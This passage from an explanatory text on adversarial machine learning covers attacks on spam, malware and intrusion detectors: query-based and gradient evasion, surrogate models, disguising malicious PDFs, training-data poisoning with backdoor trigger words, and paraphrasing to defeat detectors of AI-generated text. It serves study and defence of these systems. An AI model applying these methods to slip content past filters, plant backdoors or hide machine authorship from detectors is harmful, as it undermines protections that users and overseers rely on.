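For that cell Barreno and colleagues suggest the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that only records which words occur. This works only if the filter trains on the harmless version before the advertisement goes out. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues doubt that spammers can easily get users to label spam as legitimate. They find it more plausible that users will label legitimate mail as spam, which favours the causative availability attack. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning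 Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes unusable. A spammer could gain from this, because a user who keeps losing legitimate mail may switch the filter off.

The exploratory availability cell is nearly empty. In the forged-sender example, the filter makes no mistake, since the replies are genuine mail. Barreno and colleagues suspect that attackers who want to cause disruption but can't influence training have easier ways to do it than attacking the learned part of a system.

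Huang and colleagues added a third violation, *privacy*, in which the attacker uses the detector to obtain confidential information. For instance, an attacker could submit PDFs with features typical of a certain author to a malware detector. Whether the detector flags them may reveal something about that author's files in the training data.

Two of the terms vary in meaning between papers. In 2006 an availability attack meant causing so many errors of both kinds that the system became useless, but in the 2010 paper it means denial of service, usually through false positives. "Targeted" has a second sense in work on image recognition, where it can mean that the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call this *error specificity* to distinguish the two senses. The second sense makes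 no difference for a detector with only two labels, because each input has only one possible wrong label.

### What the attacker knows

Huang and colleagues divide what the attacker knows into the learning algorithm, the features and the data. Someone who knows all three completely can usually rebuild the detector. For example, anyone who has the toy filter's five words, its counting rule and its 2,000 training messages can work out the weights. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) lists the detector's parameters separately, because an attacker may get the weights without the data. It also lists feedback, such as seeing which messages get past the filter.

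Biggio and Roli group the combinations into three levels.

| Level | What the attacker has | With the toy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge ("white box") | Everything | The table of weights and the cut-off |
| Limited knowledge ("grey box") | The features and usually the algorithm, but not the training data or parameters | The five words and the counting rule |
| Zero knowledge ("black box") | Supposedly none of these, only answers to queries | An account behind the filter |

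An attacker with limited knowledge can collect similar data, train a *surrogate model* to stand in for the real detector, and design the attack against the surrogate. The surrogate need not be very accurate. If one trained on a spammer's own mail gave "meeting" a weight of −0.9 and "agenda" −1.1, it would rank the two words in the wrong order, but adding all three harmless words would still work.

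### What the attacker can change

Attackers also differ in how much data they can change. Huang and colleagues distinguish an *insertion* model, where the attacker controls a few examples completely, from an *alteration* model, where the attacker can change many or all examples but only to a limited degree. The insertion model suits a spammer, who writes whole messages but only some of the mail that a filter trains on. The alteration model suits someone who adds traffic to a busy network, where each measurement also includes other users' traffic.

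Attackers cannot change every feature freely. A sender chooses the text of an e-mail but not the routing information that mail relays add on the way. A malware author has to keep the program working. Inserting code that never runs is safe, but deleting an instruction may break the program, so the author can safely increase the instruction count but not reduce it. Biggio and Roli represent such restrictions by a set of *feasible modifications*, Φ.

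Attackers must also send a real e-mail or program, not a list of feature values. Huang and colleagues point out that an object with the desired values may be hard to construct, and that for some combinations no such object exists. This is hardly an obstacle with the toy filter, because a message can contain any selection of the five words.

### Attack as constrained optimisation

Once we have fixed the goal, knowledge and capability, finding the best attack is a mathematical problem. Biggio and colleagues work this out for a linear spam filter whose weights the spammer knows. Let xᵢ be 1 if word i occurs in the original message and 0 if not, let x′ᵢ be the same for the altered message, and let wᵢ be the word's weight. The spammer solves

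minimise Σ wᵢx′ᵢ subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max.

The second sum counts the changed words, and n_max is the maximum number of changes allowed. To solve the problem, the spammer goes through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight. The spammer removes words with positive weights, for instance by misspelling them, and adds missing words with negative weights, stopping after n_max changes.

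For the spam message with "free" and "winner", the lowest possible scores are as follows. The filter flags scores above 1.0.

| Changes allowed | Misspelling and adding words | Adding words only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −2.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 0.7 |

A spammer who can misspell words needs two changes to get past the filter, while one who can only add words needs three. The filter and the spammer's knowledge are the same in both columns, and only the changes the spammer can make differ.

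In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the adversary looks for the smallest change that gets past the filter. Here the spammer makes every allowed change to push the score as low as possible. Biggio and colleagues justify this in their 2014 chapter by noting that a defender who moves the cut-off slightly can catch attacks that barely pass. Lowering the toy filter's cut-off from 1.0 to −0.5 would catch the spam that scores 0 after two changes. After five changes the spam scores −2.8, the same as Anna's message about Monday's agenda, so no cut-off can catch one without the other.

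The general version in *Wild Patterns* covers poisoning too:

D* ∈ arg max A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D).

D is the attacker's original set of examples, D′ is an altered version of that set, θ is the attacker's knowledge, and A is a measure of the attack's success. For evasion, A could be how confidently the detector classifies the inputs as legitimate, and for poisoning, it could be the number of errors the detector makes after training on D′.

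### The security evaluation curve

Testing a detector at a single value of n_max is not very informative, because we rarely know how much an attacker is willing to change. A *security evaluation curve* plots the detector's performance as attack strength increases, starting with the ordinary test result at strength zero.

Two hypothetical spam filters, A and B, each have a false positive rate of 1%. Filter A relies heavily on a few informative words, while filter B spreads its weights over many. The table shows the share of spam each detects when a spammer with perfect knowledge can change up to five features per message.

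| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 98% | 94% | 82% | 60% | 33% | 12% |
| Filter B | 95% | 93% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 72% |

A does better on an ordinary test, but B does better once spammers make two or more changes. The choice depends on how common capable attackers are. If a share q of the spam comes from spammers who make the best five changes and the rest is unaltered, A detects 98 − 86q per cent and B detects 95 − 23q per cent. B is better when q exceeds 3/63, or about 5 per cent.

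Real detectors can differ in the same way. Biggio and colleagues trained eight linear spam filters on 10,000 e-mails and tested them on the next 10,000. The filters combined two learning algorithms with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. All eight performed very similarly without an attack, but their performance fell at very different rates as the attack grew stronger. One filter with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. Changing 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter, was still enough to get all the spam through.

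Another experiment compared two versions of an anomaly-based intrusion detector while an attacker added packets to the training data. The version that followed individual training packets more closely performed slightly better without an attack. It fell behind once about 1% of the training packets were the attacker's, because it also learned to treat packets similar to each injected one as normal. The other, smoother version hardly declined until the attacker's share exceeded 30%.

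Each curve applies only to the attack and data used to produce it. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the data and gives only general guidance on simulating attacks, so a designer must decide which changes are realistic in a given application.

### Does a zero-knowledge attacker exist?

Some researchers have claimed that attackers who can query a detector can defeat it without any real knowledge of its features, algorithm or training data. Biggio and Roli object that such attackers do know something. They know the detector's task, and therefore roughly what kind of data it was trained on. They also need some idea of which changes could affect its features. For example, if a malware detector runs each program and records what it does, inserting code that never runs will not change the detector's output, and the attacker will learn nothing.

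The spammer from the first section, who sends ordinary spam until something passes, comes closer to zero knowledge and doesn't need to know anything about the features. But this method depends on getting feedback, which is a form of knowledge, and on not caring which message gets through. A spammer who has to deliver one particular advertisement must find changes to it that affect the score. "Zero knowledge" is therefore best read as "no inside information", and experimenters should state what the attacker could guess and how many queries they allowed.

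### Is it prudent to assume the worst?

Many evaluations assume the attacker has perfect knowledge. One reason is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. SpamBayes, for example, has public source code. Training data are easier to keep secret, but in 2006 Barreno and colleagues doubted how much this helps, since an attacker who knows the problem already knows something about the data. Another reason is that if the evaluation uses the best possible attack, an attacker with the same goal and capability but less knowledge cannot do more damage.

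This guarantee holds only if the attacker uses the best attack as well as having full knowledge. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector of malicious PDFs in 2013 and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this robustness to the detector's nonlinear rule, but the attack was suited to linear detectors, and they later used a stronger attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. For the toy filter, we can compute the best attack exactly. For more complicated detectors, a search may miss the best attack, and the measured performance is then too optimistic even if the attacker knows everything.

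Worst-case figures can also mislead if we read them as forecasts. Biggio and colleagues tested an identity check that combines a face and a fingerprint and normally accepts one impostor in 1,000. An impostor with a perfect copy of the face had a 10% chance of being accepted, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint had about a 70% chance. If good enough copies are possible, these results refute the common belief that an impostor must fake both. But the 70% figure doesn't predict how many real impostors would get in, because it assumes a perfect copy, which Biggio and colleagues concede may be too pessimistic.

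The same caution applies to choosing between filters A and B. If no spammer can find out which words matter, B's advantage under attack is of no use, and B misses three more spam messages in every hundred than A. Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge is a sensible way to estimate the worst case but a poor way to predict what will happen.

In their chapter, Biggio and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with different levels of attacker knowledge and capability where necessary. Huang and colleagues did this for a detector of unusual network traffic, comparing an attacker who knew nothing about the traffic, one who could observe it at a single entry point, and one who knew the present and future traffic on every link. Nobody could know that much, but including this case showed the most the attack could achieve.

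## Manipulating inputs at test time

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input without changing the detector. For example, a spammer can add "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" to a message containing "free" and "winner", which lowers its sum in the toy filter from 3.5 to 0.7. The altered message must still advertise the prize, or the spammer gains nothing by delivering it.

For any detector that computes a score g, the attacker's problem is to

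minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, with x′ still doing what x did.

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and d measures the amount of change, for instance the number of words changed. The last condition depends on the application. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues express it in their evasion paper as x ≤ x′ for every feature. The attacker may add objects but not remove any, since removing them can corrupt the file.

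A spammer who knows the toy filter's weights can solve this problem by hand. It becomes harder if the spammer doesn't know the weights or if the score isn't a weighted sum.

### Attacking a filter through queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who can only send test messages, or *queries*, to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. The attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it passes, and can guess many of the words that the filter looks at. The cost of sending a message x is

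a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost is simply the number of words added or disguised. The attacker wants a message that passes at close to the lowest possible cost, without needing an astronomical number of queries.

For features that are either present or absent, Lowd and Meek's method starts from the message that passes and works back towards the advertisement.

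1. Undo each change in turn, and leave it undone if the message still passes.
2. Replace any two of the remaining changes with a single different change if the message still passes.
3. Repeat until neither step helps.

Suppose a spammer wants to send a message containing "free" and "winner" and starts from Anna's message about Monday's meeting, which contains "meeting", "agenda" and "regards". The two messages differ in five words. The spammer sees only the last column of this table.

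| Query | Toy-filter words in the message | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore "free" | free, meeting, agenda, regards | −0.8 | passes |
| Restore "winner" | free, winner, meeting, agenda, regards | 0.7 | passes |
| Drop "meeting" | free, winner, agenda, regards | 1.9 | flagged |
| Drop "agenda" | free, winner, meeting, regards | 1.7 | flagged |
| Drop "regards" | free, winner, meeting, agenda | 1.3 | flagged |
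| Drop "meeting" and "agenda", misspell "free" | winner, regards | 0.9 | passes |

After six queries, the spammer has reduced the disguise to two changes, misspelling "free" and adding "regards". Five more queries show that no further step helps, and two changes is in fact the minimum. The spammer has not learned any of the weights.

Lowd and Meek prove that the resulting message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose some set of m changes lowers the score by the required amount, U, but the method has stopped at a message with more than 2m changes. (For simplicity, assume that the two sets have no changes in common.) Step 1 has removed every unnecessary change, so taking away any one of the rest leaves at least 2m changes that together lower the score by less than U. The two weakest of these lower it by less than U/m between them. The best of the m changes lowers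 it by at least U/m on its own, so Step 2 would have swapped it in for those two, and the method cannot have stopped there.

Numerical features are easier for the attacker than present-or-absent ones. With a linear filter, the attacker need only change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and can use queries to get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost. With present-or-absent features, the attacker can still get within a factor of two of the minimum, even though deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the result is NP-complete. Evading a filter can therefore be much easier than reconstructing it.

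To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which fits the weights differently. Each had almost 290,000 features and flagged 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer chose words from a dictionary of 23,000, from the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or from 1,000 random words. The medians over up to 1,000 runs were as follows.

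| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Cost ÷ minimum cost | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum, and random words worked about as well as common ones. These figures exclude the runs that could not begin because the attacker found no single word that changed the filter's decision, which were 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expect that a different pair of starting messages would usually solve this.

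The number of queries is a more serious limitation. A mail provider might well notice someone sending 9,000 test messages to disguise one advertisement. It might also retrain the filter in the meantime, a case that Lowd and Meek leave open. They say that an attacker who knows more about spam could succeed with far fewer queries.

### A nonlinear detector of malicious PDFs

A word changes a linear filter's score by a fixed amount, whatever else the message contains. In a nonlinear detector, a feature's effect can depend on the other features, and for a while there was evidence that this made nonlinear detectors much harder to evade.

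In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov published *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. A PDF file is organised roughly as a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. They used paths through this tree as features, such as the path to a script that runs when someone opens the document. They attacked three kinds of detector built on these features, assuming an attacker who knows the detector completely but can only add content to a file.

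The first was a decision tree, which classifies a file by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Adding a single feature to a real malicious file was enough to evade it, and Šrndić and Laskov advise against using decision trees for security. The second was a linear *support vector machine* (SVM), whose boundary leaves the widest possible margin between the two classes. They evaded it by adding the features with the most negative weights.

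The third was an SVM with an *RBF kernel*. It compares a file with stored training examples and adds up the similarities, counting malicious examples positively and benign ones negatively. Similarity falls rapidly with distance, which makes the score nonlinear. The file that had evaded the linear SVM did not evade this one, so Šrndić and Laskov tried what they considered the strongest conceivable *mimicry* attack. They found the benign file that the detector classified most confidently and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files.

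The number of malicious files missed rose from 28 to 30. The paper gives this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut the linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but they thought an attacker would find the nonlinear transformation hard to invert.

A small example shows how an attack that works on a linear detector can fail on a nonlinear one. Suppose a detector has two features, the number of scripts and the number of pages, and stores two training files. The malicious one has one script and one page, and the legitimate one has no scripts and four pages. The score is

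g = exp(−D₁/4) − exp(−D₂/4) + 0.1,

where D₁ and D₂ are the squared distances to the malicious and the legitimate file. The detector flags positive scores. An attacker with a copy of the malicious file has to keep the script but can add pages.

| Pages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.02 | 0.59 | −0.14 | −0.57 | −0.49 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

If adding a page lowers a linear detector's score, adding ten pages lowers it ten times as much. Here, however, the file passes with three to six pages, but the detector flags it again at seven, because the file no longer resembles either training file and little is left of the score except the constant 0.1. An attacker can avoid adding too much harmless content by checking after every page whether the score is still falling, which in this example means stopping at four pages.

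### Following the gradient

The mathematical version of this check is *gradient descent*. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. For a linear detector it is just the list of weights, the same for every input. For a nonlinear detector it varies, so the attacker recalculates it at each step:

x ← x − t·∇g(x),

where t is the step size. If a step takes x further than d_max from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker doesn't have to invert the detector's transformation, only to know which way is downhill from the current point.

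Biggio and colleagues introduced this attack in their 2013 evasion paper, of which Šrndić and Laskov were co-authors. They worked out the gradients for SVMs and for neural networks. They also dealt with two ways in which the descent can fail. It can stall where the score is nearly flat, as it is around ten pages in the example. It can also wander into a region with no training data, where a low score on the attacker's copy of the detector says little about the real one. To avoid both problems, they added a term that rewards similarity to legitimate inputs:

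minimise g(x′) − λ·p(x′ | legitimate),

where p estimates how densely legitimate examples are packed around x′, and λ is the weight of this term.

The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDFs, half for training and half for testing. The features were the counts of about 100 keywords that mark types of object in a file. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords, and the cut-off was set at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear SVM. SVMs with an RBF kernel took more added keywords to evade, but the attack succeeded against them too.

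Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, so plain gradient descent made little progress. With the similarity term added, the attack succeeded against them too. A tester who had tried only the plain version would have repeated the mistake of 2013 by concluding that the detector was secure because one attack had failed.

The experiment refutes the general idea that a nonlinear rule is enough to prevent evasion. A nonlinear rule may still make evasion harder, since the attacker had to add more keywords against the RBF kernel than against the linear rule. The experiment doesn't show what gradient descent would have done to the 5,000 files in the earlier test, because these detectors used keyword counts, whereas the 2013 detector used paths.

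### An attack on a detector in service

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that other researchers had built to detect malicious PDFs. PDFrate uses a *random forest* of 1,000 decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the training data. A file's score is the percentage of trees that classify it as malicious.

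Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate without inside information. Public documents described 135 of its 202 features, and the attackers could modify 68. PDFrate scanned a file's raw bytes, while PDF readers follow an index inside the file, so they could add content that affected the detector but not the reader. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have been especially hard to disguise. Before the attack, 97 of these files scored 100%.

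Gradient descent can't be applied directly to a random forest, because a small change to a feature usually leaves every tree's output the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Šrndić and Laskov instead trained an SVM with an RBF kernel on the same kind of data, ran the gradient attack on the SVM, and uploaded the resulting files to PDFrate. They also tried a stronger version of mimicry, in which they imitated 30 benign files and kept the most successful result.

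Gradient descent lowered the median score to between 29% and 34%, depending on what the attacker knew, and mimicry lowered it to between 28% and 42%. PDFrate's designers had not specified a cut-off, but at 50%, about three quarters or more of the altered files would have passed in every attack except mimicry by the attacker who knew only the features. An independent analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

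PDFrate is a different detector from the one of 2013, but it is nonlinear too, and that did not protect it.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attack *transfers* when inputs designed to evade one model also evade another. Because attacks can transfer, the SVM could serve as a substitute for the random forest. Šrndić and Laskov explain that different learning methods rely on many of the same general statistical properties of the data, so a change that makes a file look benign to one method will often make it look benign to another.

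In the 2013 experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 files labelled by the real detector, a fifth of the number used to train that detector. The attack was only slightly less successful than with perfect knowledge. The attacker who knew only PDFrate's features copied the target less accurately, with a surrogate trained on other PDFs that correctly classified just 61% of PDFrate's training collection. The gradient attack on this surrogate still reduced the median score on PDFrate to about a third.

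Surrogates also reduce the need for queries. Lowd and Meek's spammer sent thousands of test messages, but an attacker with a surrogate can do all the searching offline and submit only the finished file to the real detector. A provider that looks for suspicious series of queries would then find none.

An attacker who lacks the detector's training data is less certain of the result. In one test, Šrndić and Laskov gave the attacker the same learning algorithm as PDFrate but different training data. The attacker's random forest gave the altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. When the attacker also had PDFrate's training data, the medians were 29% from the attacker's forest and 28% from PDFrate. Having the training data therefore helped the attacker both lower PDFrate's score and predict it.

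### Small changes and confident errors

Adversarial examples became famous through work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that almost imperceptible changes to a picture could make a deep neural network, one with many layers of computation, misclassify it. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers had wanted to find out what such networks learn, and expected that only visible changes to the object or its background would change a network's answer.

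Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters the label:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f is the label the network assigns. This is a good way to measure how sensitive a model is. For a security test, Biggio and Roli prefer the most confident error within a limit on change, and they call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed.

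The difference affects whether a disguise found on a surrogate also gets past the real filter. The two-change disguise that Lowd and Meek's method found for the toy filter scores 0.9, just below the cut-off. Suppose a spammer had found it on a surrogate, and the real filter gave "regards" a weight of −0.4 instead of −0.6. The real filter would score the message 1.1 and flag it. If the spammer had misspelled both "free" and "winner" and added "meeting", the surrogate's score would have been −1.2, and the message could have passed the real filter despite much larger errors in the surrogate's weights.

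High-confidence attacks also work on images. Biggio and Roli describe a test on a humanoid robot's vision system, which sorts pictures into 28 kinds of object. Slight changes to a picture of laundry detergent made the system classify it as a cup. Keeping the changes to an image small matters if the attacker doesn't want people to notice them. But few people inspect the internal structure of a PDF, so a malware author can make large changes as long as the file opens normally and the attack still works.

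### Feature values and working files

An attack can work in theory but fail when someone tries to build the file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the *feature space*, where an input is a list of values, from the *problem space*, where it is an actual program or document. They require anyone proposing a problem-space attack to specify which alterations the attacker can make, how the original behaviour is preserved, why the result looks plausible, and whether it survives preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. Alterations also have side effects. For example, inserting code to add one feature usually adds others.

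The attack on PDFrate had many side effects, so the modified files did not always match the feature values that gradient descent produced. For one file, those target values included a size of −426,760 bytes and an author's name that had length zero but contained eleven characters. The finished file had 26,782 bytes and an eleven-character author's name. Šrndić and Laskov changed the features one by one and hoped that the result would be close enough to the target, which it often was.

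An attack that works on feature values may fail when built into real files. PDFrate's designers simulated an attack by overwriting the values of the most important features with random values typical of benign files, and this severely reduced detection. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced the effect on feature values, but the attack was ineffective when they built real files. They could modify only five of the ten most important features, and changing some features altered others. A test on feature values can therefore exaggerate the danger, and it can also miss a better attack. The 2013 mimicry test was also run on feature values, so nobody had checked whether its two successful disguises could exist as working files.

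Attackers can also hide an attack inside a harmless file instead of disguising a malicious one. Most of the file's structure is then still that of a benign document. *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) calls this method *reverse mimicry* and reports that attacks hidden in benign PDFs easily defeated detectors based on a file's structure.

### Paraphrasing machine-written text

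Attackers who alter AI-generated text to evade a detector have an unusually easy constraint, because the text only has to keep its meaning, whereas altered malware must still run. A sentence can be reworded in many ways, and language models can do this automatically.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs. They tested it against DetectGPT, a detector that relies on the probability a language model assigns to the text. Paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. The attack didn't need any information about the detector.

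Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Paraphrasing* that newer detectors cope better with plain paraphrasing. At the same false positive rate, paraphrasing raised the detection rate by 15.03% for Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, and by 8.57% for RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model. This may be because the paraphrase is itself machine-written.

Cheng and colleagues then used a different detector as a surrogate to guide the paraphrasing model towards wording that the surrogate scored as human. The guided paraphrases reduced the detection rate by 98.96% for Fast-DetectGPT, by 64.49% for RADAR and by 87.88% on average across all the detectors tested, mostly with only a slight loss in text quality. Plain paraphrasing also rewords the whole text, so the difference in results comes from using a detector's score to choose the words.

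## Manipulating the training data

A spammer can *poison* a filter by tampering with the examples it learns from. The spammer may then be able to send ordinary spam undisguised, whereas evading the filter requires disguising every message.

Many attackers can add to a company's training data, though few can edit what is already stored. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of malware collections, which often take in samples from websites and from honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks). Adding data is even easier for spammers. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumes only that the attacker writes the body of a message and that the victim correctly labels it as spam. If the filter retrains weekly, the attacker has a new chance to influence it each week.

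Poisoners can have three different aims, a division that Cinà and colleagues also use in their survey of the subject.

| Aim | Inputs that the detector gets wrong | Example with a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of accuracy | Many inputs of all kinds | So much legitimate mail lands in the junk folder that the user switches the filter off |
| Error on chosen inputs | One or a few that the attacker has in mind | A competitor's bid never reaches the customer |
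| Backdoor | Any input that contains a *trigger*, a pattern known to the attacker | Spam passes if it contains a certain made-up word |

A test on ordinary mail reveals a general loss of accuracy if the test messages are clean. It usually misses an error on a single message the attacker chose, and it misses a backdoor unless the trigger occurs in the test data.

### Poisoning the toy filter

Suppose a shopkeeper wants a rival's mail about meetings to land in the junk folder. He sends 400 spam messages that contain "meeting" and none of the toy filter's other words, and the filter's maker adds them to the 1,000 spam messages in the training data. "Meeting" now occurs in 490 of 1,400 spam messages instead of 90 of 1,000, while its share of legitimate mail stays at 30%. The word's weight rises from −1.2 to ln(0.35 / 0.30) ≈ +0.15.

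The weights of the other four words change too. Because the attack messages contain none of these words, each becomes rarer in spam by a factor of 1.4, and its weight falls by ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34. With the cut-off still at 1.0, the effect on four of the earlier messages is as follows.

| Message | Sum before | Sum after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: "Are you free for a meeting?" | 0.8 | 1.8 | now flagged |
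| Legitimate: "Agenda for Monday's meeting. Regards, Anna" | −2.8 | −2.1 | still passes |
| Legitimate: "Feel free to call. Regards, Tom" | 1.4 | 0.7 | now passes |
| Spam: "You are a winner! Claim your free prize" | 3.5 | 2.8 | still flagged |

The word "meeting" no longer protects legitimate mail, although Tom's message happens to benefit. The attack is not very efficient, because Anna's message still gets through even though the shopkeeper's messages make up a sixth of the enlarged training data. The filter would flag a message for the word "meeting" alone only if the word occurred in 82% of spam, and the shopkeeper would have to send about 3,900 messages to reach that level.

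A backdoor takes far fewer messages. Suppose the filter learns a weight for every word, and an attacker sends the victim 20 harmless messages containing the made-up word "quillon". The victim labels them as legitimate. No spam contains the word, and ln 0 is undefined, so the filter uses a common fix and counts, in each class, one imaginary message with the word and one without it. The weight of "quillon" is then

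ln [(1 / 1,002) / (21 / 1,022)] ≈ −3.0.

The prize message from the table scored 3.5 before the attack. With "quillon" added, it scores about 0.5 and passes. Mail without the word gets almost exactly the same scores as before.

### Anticipating the training

The shopkeeper could predict the new weights because the toy filter learns by counting. In general, a poisoner has to choose training examples while anticipating what the learning algorithm will make of them. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels:

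maximise A(w*) over all P in Φ,

where w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w) over w.

As in the general formula for attacks, A measures the attacker's success and Φ contains the permitted choices. D is the clean training data, P is the set of examples the attacker adds, L is the training loss, and w* are the weights that training produces. The lower level is ordinary training. The upper level takes a lot of computation because, in principle, the attacker has to retrain the detector for every candidate P.

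Nelson and colleagues observed that, in SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack message does not affect the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it. The attacker therefore gains by including in attack messages every word that future legitimate mail might contain.

A support vector machine has no such shortcut, because moving one training point can change the whole boundary. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the equations that hold at the end of SVM training. Those equations must still hold after an attack point moves slightly, so the attacker can calculate how the boundary will move. The attacker can then apply the gradient method of the evasion attacks to the training point, shifting it in the direction that most increases the loss on separate data, retraining, and repeating.

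One experiment tested the attack on pictures of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each task of telling two digits apart. A single attack image with a false label raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. However, the training set was tiny, and the attacker knew all of it and chose the label. The experiment doesn't measure how often a real attacker would meet these conditions.

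### Disabling SpamBayes

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Ignoring an adjustment for words with few examples, the score is

p_S / (p_S + p_H),

where p_S and p_H are the shares of spam and legitimate messages that contain the word. The filter combines the scores of up to 150 of the message's most informative words and labels the message as spam, legitimate or "unsure".

In the *dictionary attack* of Nelson and colleagues, every attack message contains a whole dictionary. They used either 98,568 words from a spelling checker or the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an early online discussion system. They drew training sets of up to 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made the spam filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

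The dictionary attack needs only 1% of the training messages, much less than the shopkeeper needed, because most words are rare. A word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0.09, a clear sign of legitimate mail. After 101 dictionary messages, it occurs in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score is 0.83. For a word as common as "meeting", the same attack raises the score only from 0.23 to 0.26. An ordinary message contains many rare words, and the attack raises all their scores at once.

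The attack is also larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues point out that when the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Anyone who looked at message length would notice such an attack.

In a *focused attack*, the attacker tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, and needs only the words likely to occur in it. The attacker might guess the names of the competing company, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 20 target messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets.

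The direction of the attack's effect is more certain than its size. The paper reports that the filter misclassified 32% of the targets when the attacker sent 100 messages and knew half the target's words. Barreno, a co-author, gives nearly 100% for the same attack in his thesis, written a few weeks later. One possible reason is that, in the thesis, he made sure the technical headers of the attack messages matched their contents, so that SpamBayes would read the planted words correctly.

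### Gradual poisoning of a network detector

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector that monitors a whole backbone network. The detector uses *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. It raises an alarm if a combination of four such patterns leaves too much of the traffic unexplained.

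The attacker controls one of the network's access points and plans to flood a destination with traffic. During the week before, the attacker sends irregular bursts of junk traffic, called *chaff*, along the same route. PCA bases its normal patterns on variation in the traffic, so the bursts can make variation along that route one of those patterns. The patterns then account for more of the flood, which leaves less unexplained traffic to trigger an alarm.

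Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on traffic from Abilene, a research network with 12 access points, measured every five minutes. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. An average of 4% more traffic on the poisoned links doubled that rate, and 10% more raised it to 24%. The most effective attack added more chaff when the route was already busy, so the attacker needed to know how much traffic was passing through the access point.

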